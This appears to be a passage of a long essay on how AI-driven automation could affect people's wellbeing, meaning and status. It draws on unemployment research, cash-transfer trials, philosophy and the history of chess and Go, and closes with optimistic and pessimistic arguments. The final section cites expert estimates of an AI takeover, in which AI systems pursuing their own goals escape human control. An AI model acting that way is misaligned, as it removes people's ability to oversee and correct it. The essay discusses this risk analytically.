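Unhappy people may be more likely to lose their jobs, so simply comparing employed and unemployed people may exaggerate the harm of unemployment. *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, 2022) combined 29 studies that followed people over time. The average unemployed person's wellbeing was lower than that of about 63 per cent of employed people. Among people out of work for a year or more, the figure rose to about 78 per cent. Men lost more wellbeing than women. Gedikli and colleagues also found that low wellbeing made later unemployment more likely, so people can get stuck in a cycle.

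Factory closures give cleaner evidence because they put people out of work whether or not they were already unhappy. Chan and colleagues describe a Danish study in which workers who lost their jobs this way were 79 per cent more likely to die in the year it happened, and still 11 per cent more likely twenty years later. Few people of working age die in any one year, so the rise started from a low base, but it happened despite Denmark having one of the world's more generous welfare systems.

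Day-to-day mood is a partial exception. Some studies find that unemployed people feel about as good from hour to hour as people with jobs, because they replace work, which many dislike, with leisure. But they are less satisfied with their lives as a whole. A government that tracked only mood might therefore conclude that mass unemployment did no harm.

### Lottery winners and monthly cheques

Lottery winners help to show how many people would stop working if they could afford to, because they lose neither income nor the choice of whether to work. Chan and colleagues report that in several American and Swedish studies, 85 to 89 per cent of winners kept working. The average prize was just under $400,000 in the Swedish study and $7.2 million in one of the American ones.

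A lottery prize of $400,000 yields $16,000 a year at a 4 per cent return, about what the worked budget for AI-driven wage losses could pay each person as a basic income. Swedish winners mostly used the money to work more flexibly, some by taking a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time and others by cutting their hours. Over a lifetime, winners give up earnings worth about 11 per cent of the prize, or $44,000 on a win of $400,000. The economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish players between 5 and 22 years after the draw and found that winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, though the effects on their happiness and mental health were smaller.

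Unlike a prize, a basic income would arrive every month. In the largest American trial of monthly payments, which began in 2020, researchers gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. A comparison group of 2,000 got $50 a month. The economist Eva Vivalt and her colleagues found that the larger payment led people to work one to two hours less a week and that they spent most of the extra time on leisure. Stress fell and mental health improved in the first year, but these gains had faded by the second.

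Neither group faced the situation that AI might create. The winners could go back to the same colleagues, and the people in the trial knew that the payments would end, so leaving a good job would have been rash. Permanent payments might reduce work more. The fading gains suggest that money alone has a limited effect on how people feel, but $12,000 a year is not enough to live on, and most recipients still had to worry about earning the rest.

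Chan and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, call purely financial measures such as basic income "highly insufficient". They say they left out studies of basic income because most recipients still work, so they infer their conclusion from other groups. A direct test would give some people money and pay others the same amount to work.

### Paid work against the same amount of cash

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test in Bangladesh's camps for Rohingya refugees from Myanmar. The law bars the refugees from formal jobs. Of the 745 participants, 11 per cent had worked in the previous month, and 78 per cent met the threshold for depression on a standard questionnaire.

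The researchers randomly assigned participants, by neighbourhood, to three groups for eight weeks. The control group received 50 taka a week (about $0.60) for answering a short survey. The cash group received 450 taka a week for the same survey. The work group earned 150 taka a day for an average of three days a week, or about 450 taka a week. Its members walked around their part of the camp four times a day and marked on picture sheets what fifteen neighbours were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day, and the researchers told the workers that aid organisations would use the information to plan services.

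On an index that combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and three similar measures, the work group gained 0.21 over the control group. The cash group gained 0.06, too little to distinguish from chance. Work reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations, nearly the gap in severity between refugees who had lost a relative or close friend in the violence in Myanmar and those who had not. The workers also did better on tests of memory and arithmetic. Cash raised life satisfaction about as much as work did.

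Hussam and colleagues then offered the workers one more week, saying that they did not have the funds to pay everyone the usual wage. About 70 per cent were willing to work for nothing. The researchers offered these people 200 taka to answer a brief survey instead. This was more than a day's pay and about as much as the average participant had in savings, but most still chose the unpaid work. The figures in the full paper imply that 55 per cent of all the workers turned down the money, but the abstract gives 66 per cent.

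The experiment offers some clues about why. Workers who got a calendar with their shifts marked on it did no better than those who got a blank one, and a certificate for future employers made no difference either. The clearest change was in how valuable people thought they were to their families. Men ranked themselves higher when they worked and slightly lower when they received only cash, while women ranked themselves higher in both cases. Men were the traditional breadwinners in this community, so a payment for doing almost nothing may have reminded them that they had lost that role.

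The camp is an extreme setting. The participants had few other ways to pass the time, the employer was kind, and the job lasted only two months. Much of what they valued may have been relief from enforced idleness. A person with money, a car and a running club would need that relief less. Still, seven and a half hours of work a week, half of what Keynes predicted, was enough to produce the effect.

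### Why retirees do better than the unemployed

Retired people lack nearly as many of Jahoda's latent benefits as the unemployed do, and Paul and colleagues found that they report even less social contact than the unemployed. Yet over 90 per cent of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. In a long-running study that Chan and colleagues cite, wellbeing hardly changed at retirement for about 70 per cent of people, and fell and then recovered for another 25 per cent.

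Chan and colleagues think choice explains much of the difference. Unemployed people by definition want a job, whereas most retirees decided to stop. The 20 to 30 per cent of retirees who felt forced out by illness, an employer or family duties report worse mental and physical health than the others, even after researchers allow for earlier health and income. Similarly, a study of mothers found that those at home who wanted a job fared worst, even compared with those who worked for the money and would have preferred to stay at home.

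Choice can't be the full explanation, though, because unemployed people also feel better when they reach pension age. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) used German survey data to follow people who went straight from unemployment into retirement. Their incomes and daily routines hardly changed, but their life satisfaction rose by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. People who retired from a job gained nothing on average. *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, cites a comparison with newlyweds, whose gain is about half as large. In a summary of their work, Hetschko and colleagues add that the gain was even larger for people whose retirement was outside their control, the opposite of what one would expect if only choice mattered.

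Hetschko and colleagues attribute unemployed people's gain in well-being at retirement to a social norm. People expect healthy adults of working age to have a job, but they don't expect it of retired people. This would also explain why men, who face more pressure to be earners, gained more than women. But retirement also ends the humiliation of applying for jobs, and a pension may feel safer than benefits that an official can stop. One summary of the study suggests that hope of finding work keeps unemployed people unhappy. If so, a 50-year-old translator might feel better once he accepted that his job was never coming back, but a government would be unwise to encourage him to give up while there was still work he could do.

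Other evidence for the norm is mixed. In a British study, unemployment hurt people less when their partners or many people in their region were also out of work. Chan and colleagues also cite Gedikli and colleagues for the claim that unemployment does more harm in countries with a stronger norm to work. But that result depends on excluding one study, which supplied four-fifths of the people in the strong-norm group. With that study included, the harm was almost the same in countries with strong and weak norms. A separate test using each country's exact score showed no significant link.

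Retirees also find substitutes for work. Older people who volunteer tend to have better health and more sense of purpose. The benefits appear at one hour a week, grow little beyond two, and are larger for people who feel appreciated. Healthy and cheerful people are more likely to volunteer, so studies of volunteering probably overstate its benefits. Volunteering may also help most when a person's social standing is already secure. One hour a week in a charity shop might suit a retired teacher but do little for a man of 30 whose friends all have careers.

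Early retirement also causes memory and other mental abilities to decline, according to researchers who compared countries with different pension ages. Later studies in Britain and the United States reached the same conclusion. If most people stopped working at 35, the decline might continue for many more years unless they found something else mentally demanding to do.

### Living on somebody else's income

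Citizens of the Gulf states come closest to living on wealth that their own work did not produce. In 2001 the public sector employed more than 60 per cent of working citizens in most of these countries, and 90 per cent in the United Arab Emirates. Chan and colleagues find that public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private ones. This is unsurprising, since public jobs were secure and better paid, with lighter workloads. Many young people preferred to stay unemployed until one became available.

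The arrangement depended on the price of oil. After the price crashed in 2014, governments cut subsidies and often repressed public protest. Citizens whose incomes came from the state had little to bargain with. Writers on gradual disempowerment expect the same danger from AI.

Spouses who depend on a partner's earnings face the same danger on a smaller scale. Women with their own money are more likely to leave unhappy marriages but no more likely to leave happy ones, so having their own money matters even to people who never use it to leave. Among couples who divorce after 50, women's standard of living falls by 45 per cent on average and men's by 21 per cent. A citizen who depended on a state income would find it even harder to leave, because she would need another country to take her in.

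### Where the comparisons break

None of these groups lives in a society where most work is optional.

| Group | How it resembles such a society | Where the comparison breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | They lost their work without choosing to | Most are short of money, and other people expect them to find a job |
| Lottery winners | They can afford to work less | Their jobs and colleagues are still there |
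| People in the American cash trial | They get regular money without conditions | The payments were small and temporary |
| Retirees | Nobody expects them to work | They can look back on a career |
| Gulf citizens | They share income that their work did not produce | Most still have jobs, and foreigners do much of the hard work |
| Dependent spouses | Somebody else earns the income | Their families need the unpaid work they do |
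| Rohingya refugees | Adults live on aid with little to do | They have lost their homes, and the law keeps them from working |

When people lose their jobs, others nearly always still work, and the jobless judge themselves by that standard. If almost everyone stopped working, the stigma might weaken, as the British study suggests. Chan and colleagues therefore expect uneven automation to do more psychological harm than general automation. If AI took the jobs of half the lawyers and none of the nurses, those lawyers would be idle among people who still went to work. Employees might suffer too, since high unemployment around them makes them fear for their own jobs.

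The evidence is thinnest for people who never start a career. Retirees and lottery winners have usually had years to learn a skill and make friends at work. In Marienthal, the researchers offered a pair of new trousers for the best essay by an older child or teenager on "How I see my future". Only fifteen entered, five of them apprentices. The apprentices described specific plans, such as becoming a cutter in a good tailoring business. The others wrote hopefully about socialism or world revolution but had no plans of their own. These teenagers were also poor, so well-fed ones might do better, but a government would most need to learn more about people aged 18 to 25.

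### A checklist for replacements

A scheme that replaces jobs should do better than a cheque on the things that people without work seem to miss. The evidence suggests seven questions to ask of it:

1. Can people refuse to take part, and join later if they change their minds?
2. Do they have enough money whether or not they take part?
3. Does somebody need the result, and would anyone notice if it didn't get done?
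4. Do other people expect them at a particular time?
5. Would their families and neighbours respect them for doing it?
6. Do they have to keep learning?
7. Could the organiser take it away overnight, and what would they have left if that happened?

**Volunteering** does well on the first and third questions, since nobody has to do it and food banks need people. It is weak on the second unless volunteers have income from elsewhere, and on the fifth for younger adults, at least while most of their friends have paid jobs. Governments could improve it cheaply by paying coordinators to give volunteers regular shifts and thank them.

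Civic service, in which people spend a fixed period working for the public, could earn more respect if people from every background did it. The Civilian Conservation Corps, which put young American men to work on conservation projects during the Depression, lengthened its members' lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6 per cent. Earnings rose because employers later wanted the men's labour, so a future programme might not have the same effect. Compulsory service would include everybody, but people would not be free to refuse it. Letting them choose their dates and tasks would make it feel less forced, though someone who hated all the options would still feel like a conscript.

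**Guaranteed employment** does best on money and routine, and the refugee experiment suggests that a few hours a week might be enough. It is weakest on the third question. The refugees believed that aid organisations needed their counts of neighbours, and the job might have done much less for their self-respect if everybody had known that cameras and AI could do the counting for almost nothing. The safest jobs to guarantee are those in which people want a human being, such as visiting someone who lives alone. The Gulf states illustrate the seventh question. A law that let workers build up their own savings or shares would give them some protection.

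Governments could test these schemes before many people need them. A trial could give everyone in a group of towns a secure income, and in half the towns also offer an optional paid job of about eight hours a week. Dividing the trial by town instead of by individual would let neighbours face the same choice, which might change what they expect of one another. The trial would need to run for at least five years, because the benefits of the American payments faded quickly.

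## Whether achievement, status and meaning survive better machines

A trial could show whether people feel better with an optional job than with money alone, but not whether they are right to be satisfied. Someone kept content by a harmless drug might score well on every questionnaire, yet many people would not want her life. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, she is missing, and their answers lead to very different expectations of life among machines that do everything better than people.

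### Three views of a meaningful life

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, the philosopher Susan Wolf (2007) argues against what she calls the Fulfilment View, the common belief that a life is meaningful if you spend it on whatever you love. She tests it on Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a stone uphill for ever. Another philosopher, Richard Taylor, had imagined the gods injecting Sisyphus, out of pity, with something that made him love rolling stones. Taylor thought this would make Sisyphus's life good. Wolf disagrees, because nothing ever comes of the work. She suspects that Sisyphus might even be worse off, since he must now be either deluded about the stone or too dull to imagine anything better.

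Wolf also rejects the view that doing something worthwhile makes a life meaningful whether or not one cares about it. If Sisyphus's rolling stone scared vultures away from a nearby town, but he neither knew nor cared, his life would seem no more meaningful. She has similar doubts about an assembly-line worker who knows his job is useful but takes no pride in it.

Wolf's own view combines the two. She says meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", so a person has to love something that deserves it. She also has to act on that love, for example by creating, protecting or honouring the thing she loves. Philosophy, basketball and caring for a disabled partner all qualify, but sudoku and copying out *War and Peace* by hand do not.

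If fulfilment is enough for a meaningful life, better machines threaten meaning only when they spoil people's enjoyment, and a drug would be as good a remedy as a new hobby. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, jokes that a perfect society could alter people's brains until they begged for less meaning. The threat is much greater if meaning depends only on worthwhile results, because a doctor adds little by making a diagnosis that a machine would have made sooner.

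On Wolf's view, a lot of meaning would survive better machines. She doesn't require a cellist to be the best, and a superhuman machine cellist would not make music any less worth loving. People would find it harder to protect the things they love if machines protected them better, but they could still create and honour them. The difficulty is that somebody has to judge which activities deserve love. Wolf thinks basketball has value apart from the player's interest in it, but sudoku does not. A sudoku fan could reply that a puzzle is elegant whether or not she likes it. If millions of people came to spend their days on games, whether their lives were meaningful in Wolf's sense could depend on who was right.

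### The argument that achievement disappears

The philosophers Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, start from Wolf's view. They argue that automation creates an achievement gap, the loss of chances to accomplish something difficult and valuable because machines now do it. Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, a 2025 essay by a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, considers two further losses, of discovery and of service to others. Together they make the following argument:

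1. Achievement is an important part of a meaningful life. Its size depends on the value of the result, how far the result was the person's own doing and what it cost her. It can also matter whether she acted freely.
2. When machines take over most of a job, the people who remain maintain the machines, follow their instructions or supervise them.
3. Maintenance and following instructions are usually less valuable than the work the machines took over, and they demand less skill and sacrifice.
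4. Supervisors lose something too. The programmers of AlphaGo, the Go-playing system made by DeepMind, did not find its winning moves themselves.
5. Nobody can be the first to discover something that a machine has already discovered.
6. If machines met every important need, nobody could do work that other people needed.
7. People would therefore lose much of what makes their lives meaningful.

The fourth step is doubtful, since building AlphaGo was arguably a greater achievement than winning a Go match. *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) questions the whole argument as it applies to jobs. Automation may remove some achievements and make others possible, so the loss of some does not show that fewer remain overall. For example, the 16-year-old who was solving mathematical conjectures with AI in 2026 could hardly have done so five years earlier. This reply works well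 while machines still need people to choose the problems, but much less well if machines eventually choose them better than people do.

Lederman does not accept the conclusion either, though he is drawn to it. Captain Scott was devastated to reach the South Pole a month after Amundsen, and Lederman once thought that being first mattered in this way. He changed his mind by imagining that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. Fleming's life would be no worse, because he, not the aliens, relieved a huge amount of suffering. But if results matter more than being first, people would lose even more to machines that produce all the results. Lederman answers that it would be narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it deprived someone of the chance to be a hero.

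Lederman still expects to grieve for work. His wife comes from a valley in the Italian Alps where the local dialects have separate words for boiled, dried and seasoned chestnuts. The young people no longer speak these dialects, and some buy their chestnuts in a shop. They don't want the old life back, and neither do most of the old people, who remember not being sure of a meal. Lederman thinks a world without necessary work could likewise be much better overall, even if people like him, who built their lives around work, would reasonably mourn its loss. The comparison is persuasive for change across generations, but a 45-year-old who loses her profession may have forty years of mourning ahead of her.

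### Chosen difficulty

People could replace necessary work with difficulties they choose. In *The Grasshopper*, Suits (1978) defined playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles" and put games at the centre of any utopia. Golfers don't wish they could use their hands, and a mountain climber would refuse a helicopter ride (New Statesman, 2019). People still climb mountains decades after helicopters made many summits easier to reach, so better machines need not spoil a game.

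The obvious objection is that chosen obstacles feel hollow. Danaher and Nyholm agree that people cannot earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. Hopping to work on one leg is difficult, but nobody need admire it. Yet Danaher and Nyholm count the Go titles of Lee Sedol, whom AlphaGo defeated, as real achievements, because his play was excellent even if nobody needed the result. The difference seems to be that other people understand Go and have spent centuries working out what good play looks like. An obstacle that someone invents alone is much more likely to feel hollow than one that a community shares. People with little talent can benefit too, since *Games and the Good Life* finds value in playing as well as in achieving something.

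Readers of Lederman's essay disagreed about whether this would satisfy most people. One thought it hopeless without objectives that went beyond games. Another, retired for more than four years, wrote that he watches films, plays video games, doesn't look for meaning and is happy. Both may be right about themselves, which would make it hard for any single scheme to suit everyone.

The philosopher Christopher Yorke, whose argument appears in Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), objects that the promise of utopian games is unintelligible because nobody can say what they would be like. But nobody in 1900 could have described a computer game, and people enjoy them now. Alexander worries that better knowledge would ruin sport. If a computer could calculate from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly what she would lift next year, the competition would have little point. He expects team sports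 to be harder to predict, though in a world of engineered bodies it might be impossible to say what counted as an unfair advantage.

### Chess since 1997 and Go since 2016

Chess players have lived with this problem since May 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Lederman says chess has never been more popular, and Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered accounts in late 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Many of these accounts are dormant, so far fewer people play regularly. In 2020, the pandemic, a Netflix drama about a chess prodigy and the ease of finding an opponent by phone brought in many newcomers. Better computers clearly didn't prevent the boom, though they probably didn't cause it either.

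Audiences also adapted. Broadcasts of big matches now show a computer's estimate of who is winning, so an amateur can see a blunder before the grandmaster notices it. Spectators who know the best move still don't know whether the player will find it. This partly answers Alexander, since a game can stay exciting after a computer has worked out how to play it, as long as nobody can predict what the players will do.

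Computers have done some damage to top-level chess. Players memorise openings that computers have checked, and all twelve classical games of the 2018 world championship match ended in draws, though six of the fourteen in 2023 had a winner. Some leading players, including the former champion Magnus Carlsen, promote a version that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, which makes most memorised openings useless. Organisers also search players for phones, after a grandmaster was caught using one in a toilet in 2019. Chess has stayed difficult partly because people changed the rules and enforced them.

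The evidence from Go is more mixed. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, and DeepMind estimates that over 200 million people watched. Minkyu Shin and colleagues later compared 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 with the choices of a superhuman program. After such programs arrived, professionals played markedly better and tried more moves that nobody had played before. However, the number of Go players in Japan had been falling for decades before AlphaGo and continued to fall afterwards.

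Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36, with 18 world titles. He said that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Danaher and Nyholm take this as despair. They are probably right, but he had played on for more than three years after the match and had also quarrelled with the Korean professionals' association. Other professionals carried on, including Shin Jin-seo, who is 17 years younger than Lee, studied intensively with AI and became the world's top-ranked player. People who have never expected to outperform machines may find it easier to accept being second to them.

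Chess and Go are favourable cases, however, because nobody needed the result of a game. When computers took the lead, the players lost only their rank. A translator whose clients switch to AI loses the reason for her work, and few people would pay to watch her translate. Mathematics is in between, which is why mathematicians disagree about how much they have lost to AI's proofs.

### Purposes that need a particular person

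In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "solved world" where human effort has no practical use. According to Hammerton's (2024) review of the book, Bostrom considers the loss of jobs a relatively superficial problem that a good culture of leisure could solve. He worries more that people would lose the reason to do things for themselves. Even exercise would be unnecessary if tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept.

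Bostrom sorts what would remain into five categories, which The Independent calls "five rings of defence". The first is pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too easily. The second is the content of experience, such as understanding a deep truth or contemplating something beautiful. The third is activity valued for its own sake, and the fourth is artificial purposes that people give themselves, as golfers do. The fifth is purposes that arise from other people and shared traditions. In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), he argues that these are real purposes because nobody can delegate them. If Ann wants Ben himself to do something, and Ben cares about what Ann wants, he has to do it.

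Alexander finds such arrangements "a little gimmicky". Ann could promise to be sad unless Ben climbed Everest, but she would only be inventing a problem for him to solve. The idea is more convincing when nobody has arranged the need. The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, gives the example of a wedding speech. A guest who had an AI write the speech would disappoint the couple, however good it was, because they wanted his own thoughts. Similarly, believers who fast on a holy day cannot have robots fast for them.

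Bringing up children is a harder test, because a child has needs that a machine might meet better. Lederman reports Bostrom's suggestion that if a robot never lost its temper and a parent sometimes did, it might be selfish for the parent to get in the way. But in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom also calls relationships one of the sources of purpose more likely to survive. Replacing a parent with a superior robot would end a relationship that the child might value in itself. Wolf's example of visiting her brother in hospital helps to separate the quality of care from the relationship, since a machine could take better care of him but could not be his sister.

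This seems the most secure of the replies, and it fits Wolf's view that devotion to one person can make a life meaningful. It still depends on what other people want. Greenberg says that a friend prefers to discuss her problems with him, but that some of her other friends would rather talk to an AI. If the preference for AI spread, many people would find that nobody needed them, probably starting with those without close family.

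For someone in that position, Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton contrasts this with the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life has to produce something of value. Wolf would also disagree, because she thinks passively recognizing something's value is not enough. Bostrom also argues that intense pleasure and beauty could compensate for a shortage of meaning. Hammerton replies that this needs an account of how much pleasure is worth how much meaning, which Bostrom does not give.

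### Whether rebuilding would supply too much meaning

Cowen thinks these philosophers are worrying too early. In London he mocked accounts of life after AGI in which people twiddle their thumbs, play the flute or pet a sheep, and said this might come "in some very distant future". He expects a long period of rebuilding first, with a surplus of meaning. An American who goes to Kenya to save lives, for example, would have what he calls a phenomenally rich inner and outer life. Even a horse trainer would be busy learning to use AI before other horse trainers did.

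The two examples differ under Wolf's view. Saving lives in Kenya is plainly worthwhile, and someone who loved the work would have as meaningful a life as anybody. The horse trainer is mainly trying not to fall behind. She might love horses and enjoy the new tools, but the pressure to keep up is not meaningful in itself.

Cowen's surplus also leaves people out. The United States has about 90,000 local governments. If each recruited 50 residents to rewrite its rules, 4.5 million people would take part, less than 2 per cent of American adults. Changes at workplaces, schools and churches could involve many more, but only if managers and officials let them. Otherwise, most people would feel that others had imposed the rebuilding on them.

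Some people left out of the work might still feel part of it. Lederman says that his own work is in "a little backwater of human thought", yet he feels part of humanity's larger projects because he understands enough of what the leading figures are doing. A citizen who followed the arguments over a new constitution could feel the same without helping to draft it. But Lederman fears that AI's projects will become as incomprehensible to people as people's are to cockroaches, in which case people could no longer feel included even by following them.

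What happens later depends on the pace of AI progress. If new models keep overturning the rules every few months, as Cowen thinks they might, people will rebuild the same institutions again and again, which is uncomfortably close to rolling a stone uphill. If progress levels off, as he is inclined to expect, the work will eventually end and the flute players will have Bostrom's problem after all. AI might also do most of the rebuilding. Cowen's claim that people will insist on debating legitimacy for themselves is plausible for decisions that need their consent, but they may be happy to let AI do the drafting, testing and administration. The surplus could still last for the rest of his listeners' careers, but it would only postpone the problem for those who take part.

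### Lost agency and meanings that are replaced

In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo, a writer with a background in biology, thinks that AI companies misunderstand what people fear. She cites an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in which 64 per cent worried that AI would cause job losses, the most common fear in every state. The companies promise to cure diseases, but Teslo thinks people are mostly afraid of losing their role and their control over their lives, which a cure would not restore. In other polls, Americans strongly prefer new jobs to income support as a response to AI.

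People may instead want jobs because they doubt that a government would keep paying them, in which case they are worried about money. Teslo also says that curing disease would not be worth permanently devaluing most people's lives. Cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year, and many patients and their families would disagree. Teslo doesn't claim that society must accept that devaluation to cure disease.

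Her point about control is harder to answer, because it applies long before machines do everything better than people. Danaher and Nyholm describe an Amazon warehouse worker who follows a route chosen by an algorithm and dares not question it. Scripter argues that such a worker lacks autonomy, or control over what he does, more than he lacks achievement. Weekend golf or a higher wage would not restore that control, but letting workers overrule the algorithm might.

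David Chapman (2026) is much less worried. *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* asks what people would find meaningful if AI went surprisingly well (a eucatastrophe is a sudden turn of events that averts a disaster). He thinks meaning exists only in what people are doing now, so they are mistaken to look for it in the future. Old meanings fade all the time and new ones replace them. He also says work is meaningful only for a minority, and many people enjoy their coworkers' company but not the tasks. They could keep that kind of company without the tedium in something like a much improved village.

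Chapman gives no figures for that minority, and research on unemployment suggests that even dull jobs give people structure and standing that they miss once unemployed. His advice to stop living for the future also fits badly with the evidence from Marienthal, where having no plans was part of the teenagers' trouble. His argument about replacement is stronger, since few people today feel their lives are empty because they don't hunt or bring in the hay. But most people who gave up hunting and haymaking found other work that somebody needed, so the precedent is weaker for a world in which nobody's work is necessary.

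### Status in a world of plenty

People would still compete for status, however rich they became, because status is a positional good, meaning that it depends on ranking above others. Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, the first needs a longer one, and no amount of economic growth can satisfy both. Such rivalry gives people something to strive for, even though they cannot all win.

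Most people need not feel like failures, because a town can have many rankings. Chess already has separate competitions for juniors, club players and people of similar strength. Someone who would never win a national title can be the best player in her club, and her neighbour can be the best gardener in the street. This works as long as people care about local opinion, and less well if they spend their evenings comparing themselves online with the best in the world.

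People can leave machines out of these rankings. Lederman points out that nobody gave up the high jump when the aeroplane was invented, and the ancient Greeks ran races long after they had tamed horses. Lee, however, compared himself with the machine, and the title of best human player lost its value for him. Lawyers and doctors may find it harder than athletes to leave machines out, because much of their standing comes from clients who want the best advice available.

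People's wealth ranking would be the hardest to change. A clever person from a poor family can now move up by earning a high salary. If nearly all income came from machines, her wealth would depend mainly on what her parents had owned when wages collapsed. A basic income would keep her comfortable, but it would not move her up the ranking, because everybody would receive it.

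## The case for optimism and the case against

Optimists about AI expect even people near the bottom of the wealth ranking to be rich and healthy by today's standards, which would make being stuck there matter less. Pessimists doubt that most people would share in the gains, or that people would stay in charge of the machines.

### The optimistic argument

The fullest version comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagined AI that was smarter than Nobel prize winners in most fields and that companies could run in millions of copies. He then asked what would follow if everything went right. His argument, with some help from other optimists, goes like this:

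1. Powerful AI will greatly speed up medicine and economic growth.
2. Most people will eventually share the gains, because new technology usually gets cheaper and voters demand access to it.
3. People have adapted to economic changes as large as this one.
4. People who dislike AI can mostly choose not to use it.
5. People find meaning mainly in relationships and projects they love, which they can keep when machines do the work.
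6. Most people will therefore live better than they do now.

The medical claim has the most detailed support. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in biology. Scientists knew about the bacterial system behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit any gene, so he thinks a lack of insight delayed them more than a lack of laboratory time. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of medical progress into 5 to 10 years.

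Cowen says he does not believe this "at all", and that even biologists who expect a lot from AI disagree with it. He slightly overstates Amodei's claim, since the five to ten years begin only once powerful AI exists. But some of Amodei's numbers look too hopeful even on his own assumptions. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year and suggests that AI could cut them by 95 per cent or more. At 2 per cent a year, a century of progress would cut them by 87 per cent, and a 95 per cent cut would take nearly 150 years.

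Amodei's hopes for poor countries are also only just arithmetically possible. Sub-Saharan Africa produces about $2,000 per person a year. Growth of 20 per cent a year, which he calls a dream scenario, would raise that to about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten, before allowing for population growth. Better health depends much less on economic growth. Health workers eradicated smallpox in the 1970s from countries that stayed poor. Amodei expects perhaps half of AI's medical benefits to reach the poorest countries within five to ten years.

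Past economic transitions were harder on people than optimists suggest. Amodei points out that civilisation got through the changes from hunting to farming and from feudalism to industry, but many of the people involved did badly. The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Someone who started work in 1780 would have died before wages caught up. Humm (2026), in *Building The New Equilibrium Economy*, is more hopeful because societies built around wage labour are fairly recent. People have organised their lives in other ways and might do so again, though Humm distrusts the promise that new jobs will always appear.

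Amodei has since become much more worried about jobs. In January 2026 he published a second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended more for its remedies than its warnings. In it, Amodei says he would bet "pretty strongly" against AI following the usual pattern, in which displaced workers find new jobs. Farm workers could move to factories because combine harvesters couldn't do factory work. AI is acquiring general mental ability, so it could learn the new jobs too, and companies usually fix a model's weaknesses within months. He predicts that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The third premise has therefore lost one of its best-known defenders, although he still thinks the odds of a good outcome are favourable if people act decisively.

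The freedom to refuse AI is real but limited. The Amish, who decide as communities which technologies to accept, have more than doubled in number since 2000, to about 400,000. But a translator who refuses AI still has to compete with translators who use it, and nobody can opt out of a government that runs on it. Amodei thinks it would be wrong to force people to use AI, but he fears that those who refuse could become an underclass. He expects most of them to eventually accept it, as people usually do with consumer goods and medicines.

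The philosopher Stephen Cave, who directs a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence, is more cautious about grand visions. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Cave (2026) argues that averting disaster is not enough and that people have to decide what changes they want from AGI. He recommends a pragmatic utopianism of "humility and hope" that learns from the turmoil of the twentieth century. Humility matters because Soviet and Chinese planners were so sure of their farming plans that they kept to them while millions starved. Nielsen (2024) also urges caution in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, arguing that science gives people more power to damage the world as well as to improve it, so its benefits depend on enough safety.

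### The pessimistic argument

Pessimists can accept nearly everything Amodei says about medicine and still expect a bad outcome:

1. Companies may soon build AI that is far more capable than people.
2. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that such AI does what people want, and companies racing one another have little time to find out.
3. Even if AI obeys its owners, they may receive most of the income and turn it into political power.
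4. Even if governments share out the income, people may redesign their institutions badly or in haste, and some mistakes will be hard to undo.
5. Losing control, capture by a few owners and botched rebuilding could each do lasting harm, so a good future requires avoiding all three.

If each danger had a 20 per cent chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of avoiding all three would be only 51 per cent. But the dangers are connected, so even if each still had a 20 per cent chance, the chance of avoiding all three would probably be higher. For example, a government strong enough to restrain AI companies would also be better at taxing them, and might rebuild more carefully.

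### Losing control of AI

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, gave a stark warning in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of an AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own would "call the shots" and anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. If companies develop AI as fast as they can, he puts the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip".

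In an interview a week later, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly higher if companies take no precautions that would slow them down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The two estimates are compatible. A steady 10 per cent a year adds up to 27 per cent over three years, while a 50 per cent risk over the same period needs about 21 per cent a year. But both are one expert's judgements, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against.

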